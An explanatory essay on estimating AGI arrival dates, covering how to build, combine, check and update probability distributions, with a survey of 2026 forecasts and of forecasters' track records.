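Example numbers in a question can sway answers far more when the probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds of "1 in X" and given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, may be less easily swayed than the college graduates in that survey.

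The usual advice is to begin with the extremes. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a standard procedure for eliciting judgements, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before any central one, so that the central value doesn't anchor the others. For AGI, that means describing how it could arrive next year and how it could still not exist in 2070 before choosing a median. It also helps to write down your own estimate before reading anyone else's.

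AI forecasters may anchor on a fixed number of years. Sarma and colleagues mention a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made, although the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. A forecaster whose answer is "about 20 years" could check whether they would have said the same ten years ago.

### Mixing the models

By this stage a forecaster usually has several models and does not fully believe any of them. Suppose the invented funder has two. In its fast model, AI soon takes over most AI research and progress accelerates. In its slow model, obstacles hold progress back, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 34%, a little above the highest figure in Davidson's main results (28%). The funder finds both equally credible.

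To combine the two views, it multiplies each view's cumulative probability for a given date by its credence in that view and adds the results. For the end of 2029, this gives 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 6% = 30%.

| By the end of | Fast view | Slow view | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 2029 | 54% | 6% | 30% |
| 2033 | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| 2036 | 96% | 34% | 65% |

The mixture is the distribution the funder has been using, with its median at the end of 2033. For the years after 2036, suppose the fast view's last 4% falls within the next few years, while the slow view rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 90%, with the remaining 10% on "never". The mixture then reaches 80% at the end of 2062 and 90% at the end of 2082, with a 5% chance of "never".

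The mixture's median is 2033. Averaging the two views' medians, late 2029 for the fast view and the end of 2052 for the slow view, gives 2041, which is about eight years too late. The mixture gives AGI roughly a two-in-three chance of having arrived by then, and 2041 is not a likely arrival year under either view. Averaging fails because the slow view's long tail can pull the result later without limit. If the slow view's median were 2152 instead of 2052, the average would move 50 years later, but the mixture's median would stay at 2033 as long as the slow view's figures up to 2033 were unchanged.

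Adamczewski uses real answers to show how misleading it can be to average estimates given in years. The median respondent said full automation of labour would be 50% likely in 70 years, but the mean answer was 784,000 years because a few people had typed enormous numbers.

The weights deserve as much thought as the models. If the funder had put 70% on its fast view, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 would have been 40% and the median the end of 2031. Davidson also reduces the weight of any model that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by now, because it has not arrived.

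The AI Futures Project also mixes models this way. Its members extrapolate AI companies' revenue, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and the speed-up in coding, and each member chooses weights for the three methods. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident after noticing that all three gave nearly the same date. That seems reasonable only up to a point, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

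### Checking the result

A funder can test its estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 by comparing it with a bet of known odds. It imagines choosing between two tickets for the same prize, which must be worth as much to it with AGI as without. One ticket wins if AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and the other wins if someone draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 30 of them red. If the funder prefers the second ticket, its real credence is below 30%, and it can find that credence by imagining fewer red balls until it has no preference.

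**Working out the yearly chances.** The chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before, is that year's probability divided by the survival probability at the start of the year. For the funder, this is 10% in 2027 and 10/80 = 12.5% in 2029, but only 5/70 = 7.1% in 2030. Some fall makes sense, because AGI's absence at the end of 2029 would be evidence against the fast view. But a sudden fall of almost half on 1 January 2030 comes from using round figures, so no decision should depend on it.

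Your distribution should include some probability that AGI never arrives, because it might be impossible, or a catastrophe or a permanent ban might prevent it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), 28 of the 170 experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 ticked "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely. The published median of 2075 excludes those 28. Counting their answers as later than any date would have been more accurate, and would have either left the median unchanged or made it later.

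**Stating what the estimate assumes.** Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues, told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their results do not allow for a large war. If the funder's own figures assume no war, pause or strict regulation, the funder can convert them into an overall forecast. The funder considers the treaty that would rule out AGI before 2030 to be 20% likely. Suppose the treaty would also reduce the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 65% to 40%. The overall chance is then 0.80 × 65% + 0.20 × 40% = 60%.

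**Look for contradictions.** Suppose the funder had skipped the models and answered five questions by instinct:

| Question | First answer | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the chance of AGI by the end of 2029? | 30% | 30% |
| What is the chance by the end of 2036? | 45% | 65% |
| By the end of what year is it 50% likely? | 2033 | 2033 |
| By the end of what year is it 90% likely? | 2060 | 2082 |
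| What is the chance that it never arrives? | 15% | 5% |

The first answers cannot all be right. If AGI is 50% likely to arrive by the end of 2033, it cannot be only 45% likely to arrive by the end of 2036. A 90% chance by 2060 and a 15% chance of "never" are also inconsistent, because they add up to 105%.

The rules of probability required the funder to change at least one answer, but they didn't determine which. The funder could have kept the 45% and moved its median beyond 2036, but that would have meant a 10% chance of AGI in each year to 2029 and then only about 2% a year. It could think of no reason for such a steep drop, so it kept the median and raised the 45% to 65%. It then took the figure for "never" and the date for 90% from its two models.

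### Stating the result

Once the numbers are consistent, the funder has to report them to other people. Adamczewski advises against giving the median alone, and suggests including two points on the distribution even in a one-sentence summary. The funder could give a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2062. In the Forethought essay, Ord explains that most people take a single year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the prediction has failed.

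The audience will understand periods it already plans around more easily than percentiles, so the funder can divide its distribution by US presidential term, as Ord did with Kokotajlo's.

| US presidential term | Kokotajlo | Invented funder |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 20% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 25% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | 20% |
| Later (for the funder, including never) | 24% | 35% |

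Kokotajlo's figures are for a more demanding milestone, AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, so the columns are not directly comparable. An official can still conclude from either column that AGI could well arrive under this president, the next one or a much later one.

Many news outlets reported the year in the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, which shows how easily people can focus on a single year and overlook the distribution behind it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, their medians were somewhat later than 2027, which was only their most likely year. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario to explain that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

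The confusion continued when the group published new forecasts. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers including the Guardian and the Washington Post compared the old most likely year with new figures based on medians, so part of the delay they reported was just the difference between a mode and a median. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or new most likely year very prominently.

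The funder's full statement could read: "As of January 2027, we think there is a 30% chance that AI about as capable as skilled people across most cognitive work will exist by the end of 2029, a 35% chance that it will first appear in 2030–2036, a 30% chance that it will appear later and a 5% chance that it will never appear. These figures assume no major war and no treaty or regulation that slows AI development."

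## Using other people's forecasts

The funder's statement rests only on its own two models. Many people have studied the question for longer, and some can see unreleased AI systems. Their forecast dates for AGI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. A funder that gives weight to these forecasts moves from an independent impression to an all-things-considered view, a belief that takes other people's views into account.

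### Where the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The most recent forecasts predict the earliest dates for AGI, because many people shortened their timelines in November 2026 after reading a report on METR's three months inside Anthropic, where it measured how much AI speeds up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

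Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. METR's report persuaded him, as did how quickly AI went from school competitions to famous open problems in mathematics. AI research, like mathematics, contains many well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check.

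According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Leaders of AI companies expect AGI almost as soon. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will be able to do AI research and development by itself by the end of 2028 at more than 60% (X-Risk Daily, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D*). Legg's estimate of a 50% chance by 2028, reported by The Decoder, is older and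 applies to minimal AGI, a much easier target.

Some people who follow the same news are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that others are overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviews Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagree mainly about whether AI could improve itself explosively through better software, with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil gives that a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Both agree that even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

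Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, falls between them. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from hundreds of people, also gives a date in between. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Metaculus definition is too strict in requiring skill with robots and too loose in not requiring AI to carry out long projects.

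| Forecaster | Event | Forecast made | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, if there is no deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | November 2026 | Expected by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | Early 2026 | A little under 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by about 2031 |
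| Metaculus | AI that meets four conditions, including robotics | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2026 | 50% by 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | 50% by 2040 |
| LEAP experts | AGI that is on sale | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 |

### Converting a conditional forecast

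The LEAP dates are not directly comparable with the others because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying LEAP's probabilities by 0.80, the probability that AGI arrives before 2100, removes that assumption. The probability of AGI is then 0.80 × 25% = 20% by 2039 and 0.80 × 75% = 60% by 2065.

The median also moves later. The outright chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the outright median is around 2057. Reporting 2050 as the experts' outright median would therefore be about seven years too early.

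These conversions are only approximate, because each figure is a median across the panel and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Three invented panellists show how far off the result can be:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2039, if before 2100 | AGI by 2039, outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 10% |
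| Median | 80% | 25% | 10% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 20%, but the median of the panellists' own outright forecasts is 10%. The product can also be too low. If A had answered 25% to the second question, B 60% and C 10%, the medians in the first two columns would not change, but the outright median would be 24%. Calculating the outright median exactly requires each panellist's pair of answers.

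Even allowing for this, the experts expect AGI much later than the invented funder, who gives it a 65% chance by the end of 2036. The event they forecast is harder to achieve, since the AI has to be on sale at a limited cost and most of the panel has to agree that it counts. They also answered six months before METR's report. But these differences would have to shift the forecast by decades to explain the whole gap.

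### How the forecasts have moved since 2020

In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By 2025, that had fallen to about five years. It then rose a little. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each moved two years later, according to 80,000 Hours.

Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers moved in the same direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys was probably part of the reason.

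Forecasters with good records disagreed as well. In a 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political events, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that follows AI more closely, used the same definition and gave it about a 28% chance by 2030.

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed along with the forecasts. In the Forethought essay, Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that "short" used to mean 10 to 20 years. Many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI within that time.

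Individual forecasters have not all revised their timelines in the same direction. Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was 2045, and his median for full automation is now 2040. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later after 2023, then sharply earlier in 2026.

Asking the same people the same question again gives the cleanest measure of how opinion has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Its scale had ten levels, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, so the panel changed its mind far less than a reader of the November headlines might think.

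Sarma and colleagues find the general shift towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They call these methods independent. The calculations are different, but the people making them all saw the same AI systems improve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had different information.

### Track records

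No AGI prediction has been confirmed, so the evidence about who forecasts well comes from old predictions that have failed or remain open, and from predictions about smaller steps in AI progress.

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like other people's, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed looked much like those that had already failed. These findings are a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but they are weak evidence about whether AGI is near, since people can keep using a poor method until AGI arrives.

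For recent progress, the most useful comparison is by Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd took forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself and compared them with what happened over about 18 months. Most of the errors were in the same direction:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
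|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

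Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Patel reports that less than two years later, AI solved one in 88 hours.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

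The scoring has limits. Todd compared central forecasts with outcomes, and in some cases checked whether the outcome fell within his own stated range, but he did not formally score every group on the same questions. The questions are also closely related. A forecaster who expected slower AI progress in general would have been too low on nearly all of them, so the table may show one mistake several times. After eighteen months of unusually fast progress, anyone who always predicts fast progress will look more skilled than they are. Also, someone who forecasts test scores well may not forecast AGI well.

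The ranking of groups may not last either. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

Forecasters who follow AI for a living have made the same kind of mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, revisits a forecast of the length of software tasks that AI would complete about half the time by the end of 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. The author raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up, but concluded only about a month later that 24 was still too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks about 4 times as long as usual when the results were easy to check, and now puts the figure at around 20 times.

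The boldest forecasts, by contrast, have tended to overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and later revised this to about 75%. That is quite a good result for a detailed scenario, especially as its dates were earlier than its authors' median estimates.

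Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Only one of its five settled predictions came true, and company leaders made three of the four that failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions, five is a tiny sample, and a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a complete miss.

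Todd's correction is hard to apply to longer forecasts. Hassabis's two to three years could mean as many as nine if developments can take up to three times as long as leaders predict, but no more than four if they come at most a year late. Predictions about the next six months cannot show which is right. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for not giving predictions for the years before its date for powerful AI, which would have let people check sooner whether the forecast was on course.

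### Incentives, selection and shared evidence

Each group of forecasters has its own sources of error. Company leaders see the next generation of AI before anyone else, but excitement about AGI helps them raise money, and people who think AGI is impossible rarely start companies to build it. AI researchers in general are less strongly selected for believing AGI is possible, but designing algorithms is a different skill from forecasting a whole field. Those surveyed in 2022 expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

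Metaculus users who answer questions about AGI seem to be unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters are less interested in it, but they are skilled at predicting political and economic events a few months or years ahead, and that skill may not extend to an unprecedented event decades away. AI safety researchers are also a self-selected group, since someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make a career of preparing for it.

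A forecaster's incentives are a reason to check the forecast, but not to assume the opposite. Company leaders had the most obvious motive to exaggerate, yet their recent predictions were more accurate than those of forecasters with nothing to sell.

Shared evidence is a bigger problem for anyone counting opinions. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced their November forecasts more than any other source. Patel cites the same report and thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. Cotra (2026) also discusses the report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or other help. Cotra works at METR, though not on that project.

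Forecasters also influence one another's estimates. Data from Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the gain from AI coding tools was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months in an August model, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. Someone who averages all three forecasts therefore counts some of Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement twice.

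None of this is improper, and comments from colleagues catch mistakes. But if Anthropic's progress turned out to be 1.3 times its earlier rate instead of twice, several of the November forecasts would probably move later together. These forecasts should count as more than one opinion, since the forecasters reasoned from the report in different ways, but as fewer opinions than there are forecasters.

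### How far to defer

Ord argues in the Forethought essay that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over arrival dates. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive within a narrow range of years must believe that equally clever and well-informed people with other dates are almost certainly wrong. But when two equals disagree, the other person is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

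Ord's second reason is that the experts' distributions are broad. Epoch AI collected leading estimates of transformative AI in 2023, and in every one, the date by which it had a 10% chance of arriving was at least 50 years before the date by which it had a 90% chance. Ord thinks some public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person's claim that AGI could well arrive within a few years is compatible with another's that it will more likely take 10 to 20.

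A broad distribution does not justify planning around whichever date one likes best. Ord compares doing so to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also think it credible that it won't erupt.

The argument is strongest if experts still disagree after seeing one another's evidence, and they often do. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data reach very different conclusions. Erdil's median was still 2040 three weeks after METR's report. The argument is weaker if some experts have earned more trust than others. Todd's comparison gives some reason to discount forecasters who expected slow progress, but not enough to ignore them.

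Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay, including the need for a wide distribution, but replied that deferring to other experts does not make his timelines much longer. At the time, he gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated in less than two and a half years, and 50% in less than five. Taking other people's views into account makes his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later. It also raises his probability that AGI arrives very early, because some of them expect it sooner than he does.

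The two positions are closer than they appear. Deference widens a distribution at both ends, so it need not move the median far for someone whose estimate already lies between the extremes. The main disagreement is over how much to trust arguments that have not persuaded everyone else. Greenblatt thinks there are good arguments for early dates but admits that they are not clear-cut or easy for others to assess. A specialist who has spent years on those arguments can reasonably defer less than a funder who cannot tell whether they are sound.

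Greenblatt usually publishes numbers close to his independent impression, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. These happen when people adjust their forecasts towards published ones and then publish the result, so later readers mistake one person's opinion for several independent ones.

Suppose three forecasters have independent impressions of 60%, 20% and 20%, which average 33%. The first publishes 60%. The second gives equal weight to that figure and their own 20%, and publishes 40%. The third averages 60%, 40% and their own 20%, and also publishes 40%. The three published figures average 47%, and the first forecaster's impression has two-thirds of the weight in that average. If the forecaster at 60% had published last, the same impressions would have led to published figures of 20%, 20% and 33%, which average 24%.

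Publishing both numbers solves most of the problem. The funder could say, "Our own models give 30%, and after considering other forecasts we think 33%." Other people could then use the first figure in their averages and the second to understand the funder's decisions.

### Combining the numbers

Suppose three forecasters whom the funder trusts equally put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 50%, 20% and 2%. The simplest way to combine their forecasts is to average the probabilities, which gives (50 + 20 + 2) / 3 = 24%.

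The main alternative is to average log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these three forecasts have odds of 1, 0.25 and 0.0204. Their natural logarithms are 0, −1.39 and −3.89, which average −1.76. Converting back gives odds of 0.172, or a probability of about 15%.

The log-odds average is lower because one forecaster said 2%. The difference between 2% and 0.2% is large in log-odds, because the odds that AGI will arrive are about ten times lower at 0.2%. If that forecaster had said 0.2%, the average of the probabilities would have fallen only from 24% to 23%, but the log-odds average would have fallen from 15% to 7%. A forecast of exactly 0% would have made the log-odds average zero, whatever the others believed.

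Averaging log-odds makes sense when extreme forecasts reflect strong evidence. Another advantage is that if a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds, the combined odds also double, whereas the odds implied by the average probability would rise by only about two-thirds.

For AGI, averaging probabilities is usually safer than averaging log-odds. A forecast of 0.2% is more likely to reflect great confidence in one theory of AI progress than evidence that other forecasters lack, and the funder does not know which theory is right. It had the same problem with its own fast and slow views, which it also combined by averaging probabilities. Averaged probabilities for arrival before 2030, in 2030–2036, and later or never also still add up to 100%, while probabilities found by averaging log-odds separately for each period generally do not.

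The funder now combines its independent impression with the outside forecasts. It sorts those forecasts into three groups to avoid counting shared evidence repeatedly, then roughly estimates the forecast each group would give under the funder's definition of AGI. It converts the LEAP experts' implied 20% chance by 2039 to 20% by 2036, because its definition does not require AGI to be commercially available.

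| | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Early group: AI Futures Project, Patel, Christiano, Hassabis, Clark | 80% | 95% |
| Middle group: Metaculus, Greenblatt, Ord, Erdil | 25% | 55% |
| LEAP experts | 5% | 20% |
| Average of the three groups | 37% | 57% |
| Funder's independent impression | 30% | 65% |
| Half weight on each of the last two rows | 33% | 61% |

The combined figure depends a good deal on how the funder groups the forecasts. If the funder had counted the ten forecasts in the table separately, half would have come from the early group, and the combined figure for the end of 2029 would have been 40%. If the funder had counted every LEAP panellist as a separate forecast, the panel would have outweighed everyone else.

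Deferring has broadened the funder's distribution, adding three percentage points of probability before 2030 and four after 2036. Before adopting the new figures, the funder checks whether they would change its choice between the quick grant and the slow one. If it again spreads the probability evenly within each period, the quick grant is worth 8.9 units instead of 9.0, and the slow grant 8.2 instead of 8.4. The quick grant is still worth more, so the funder keeps planning with the round figures of 30% and 65%.

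## Revising the estimate, and when more precision is worth the effort

A forecaster has reason to revise a timeline estimate as time passes without AGI, which rules out the earliest dates, and when new evidence changes the odds of the remaining dates.

### When nothing happens

Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029. The hypothetical funder had put 30% on arrival by then, 35% on 2030–2036 and 35% on later or never. The two remaining probabilities must now add up to 100% in the same proportions, so the funder divides each by 70%. This gives 35/70 = 50% for 2030–2036 and 50% for later or never.

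The funder can make the same calculation at the end of every year without AGI:

| At the end of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65% | End of 2033 |
| 2027 | 61% | End of 2034 |
| 2028 | 56% | End of 2035 |
| 2029 | 50% | End of 2036 |

The median stays seven years away because the funder has only removed the years that have already passed from its original distribution. It has not changed its mind about anything, although the result looks like repeatedly postponing a failed prediction.

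The estimate also becomes less precise. At the start of 2027, the middle half of the funder's probability runs from mid-2029 to 2052. After three years without AGI, it runs from mid-2033 to 2067. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts. The project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines lengthened, because the probability would spread over more years.

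The absence of AGI by the end of 2029 also counts against the funder's fast view, which gave it a 54% chance of arriving by then, compared with 6% for the slow view. The funder's credence in the fast view therefore falls from 50% to 33%. The 50–50 split already includes this change, so if the funder marked the fast view down again, it would count the same three years twice.

### Updating on new evidence

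Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise an estimate in light of new evidence. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose that in early 2030 an independent evaluator visits the leading AI company and reports that AI now does most of the company's research. The funder thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive in 2030–2036, and a 20% chance if AGI will arrive later or never.

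| AGI arrives | Before the report | Chance of such a report | Product | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–2036 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| Later or never | 50% | 20% | 10% | 25% |

The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances. If companies might well automate most of their research even when AGI is far off, the report could have a 45% chance of appearing in that case. It would then raise the funder's estimate only from 50% to 57%.

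Much of the argument over METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is about how likely the findings would be if AI were *not* close to taking over AI research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress showed no such jump until late 2025, so its acceleration may be the same one-off gain arriving later.

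In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls in which researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

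According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence themselves, so any update they make from the assessment has to rest partly on trust in METR's judgement.

Evidence may also apply to only some of the steps towards AGI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) becomes much more confident that AI research will soon be fully automated, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Tadepalli argues that the report doesn't address whether AI that excels at AI research will quickly master everything else, which is what people with long timelines tend to doubt.

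The same evidence can move different parts of a timeline distribution in opposite directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. He also saw a reasonable case that the year's results raised the chance by 2033 because they made the existing trend look more dependable, but he thought the reasons for lowering his estimates were stronger.

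### Why revisions should be hard to predict

Before the evaluator reports, the funder can work out how each outcome would change its 50% credence in 2030–2036. There is a 40% chance of a report that AI does most of the research, which would raise the credence to 75%, and a 60% chance of no such report, which would lower it to 33%. The weighted average is 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 33% ≈ 50%, the same as the current credence. Similarly, a forecaster who expects to be at 60% next year, averaging over everything that might happen, should already be at 60% today.

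This applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2036, but not to the median date. In 2027 the funder has a 90% chance of seeing no AGI, which would lower the estimate from 65% to 61%, and a 10% chance of seeing AGI arrive, which would raise it to 100%. The average is still 65%. A series of small moves towards later dates is therefore quite normal as long as AGI has not arrived.

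A long series of moves towards earlier dates is harder to justify. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Lifland's medians for AGI, which went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been 1 in 16. One such run is weak evidence of a mistake, but many forecasters had similar runs. In Todd's comparison, nearly everyone had expected slower progress than they got.

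The usual explanation is that people react too little to each surprise, so they move in the same direction after the next one. In 2021 Lifland was discounting short timelines on the grounds that people who believe in them are more likely to go into AI safety. AI's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge then rose much faster than Lifland expected. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November 2026 updates were also late corrections, since AI companies had been describing their internal progress for months. Tadepalli thinks people moved too fast, and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Both could be right, since some people may have updated late while others moved too fast.

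Correcting for a run of revisions in one direction by continuing it would be a mistake. Lifland's next two revisions after April 2025 were both later, to 2033 and then 2035. It is safer to write down what you expect to believe in a year and why. If that differs from today's estimate for any reason beyond the possibility that AGI may not have arrived by then, today's estimate needs to change.

### Eighteen months of revisions at the AI Futures Project

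The AI Futures Project explains most of the changes to its timeline estimates, so readers can separate what its forecasters learned about AI from changes in their methods. The dates below are median estimates of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Publication of *AI 2027* |
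| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and signs that AI tools were slowing programmers down |
| December 2025–January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model, and slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New forecasting methods |
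| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | 35–65% chance before 2028, across the group | METR's report |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested treating it as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

Lifland's forecast moved four years later during 2025, and much of that shift came from changes in modelling. Correcting errors in the old model accounted for part of the move to 2033, and early results from its replacement prompted the move to 2035. Finding an error is a good reason to change a forecast, but other people learn little about AI from it unless they were relying on the same model.

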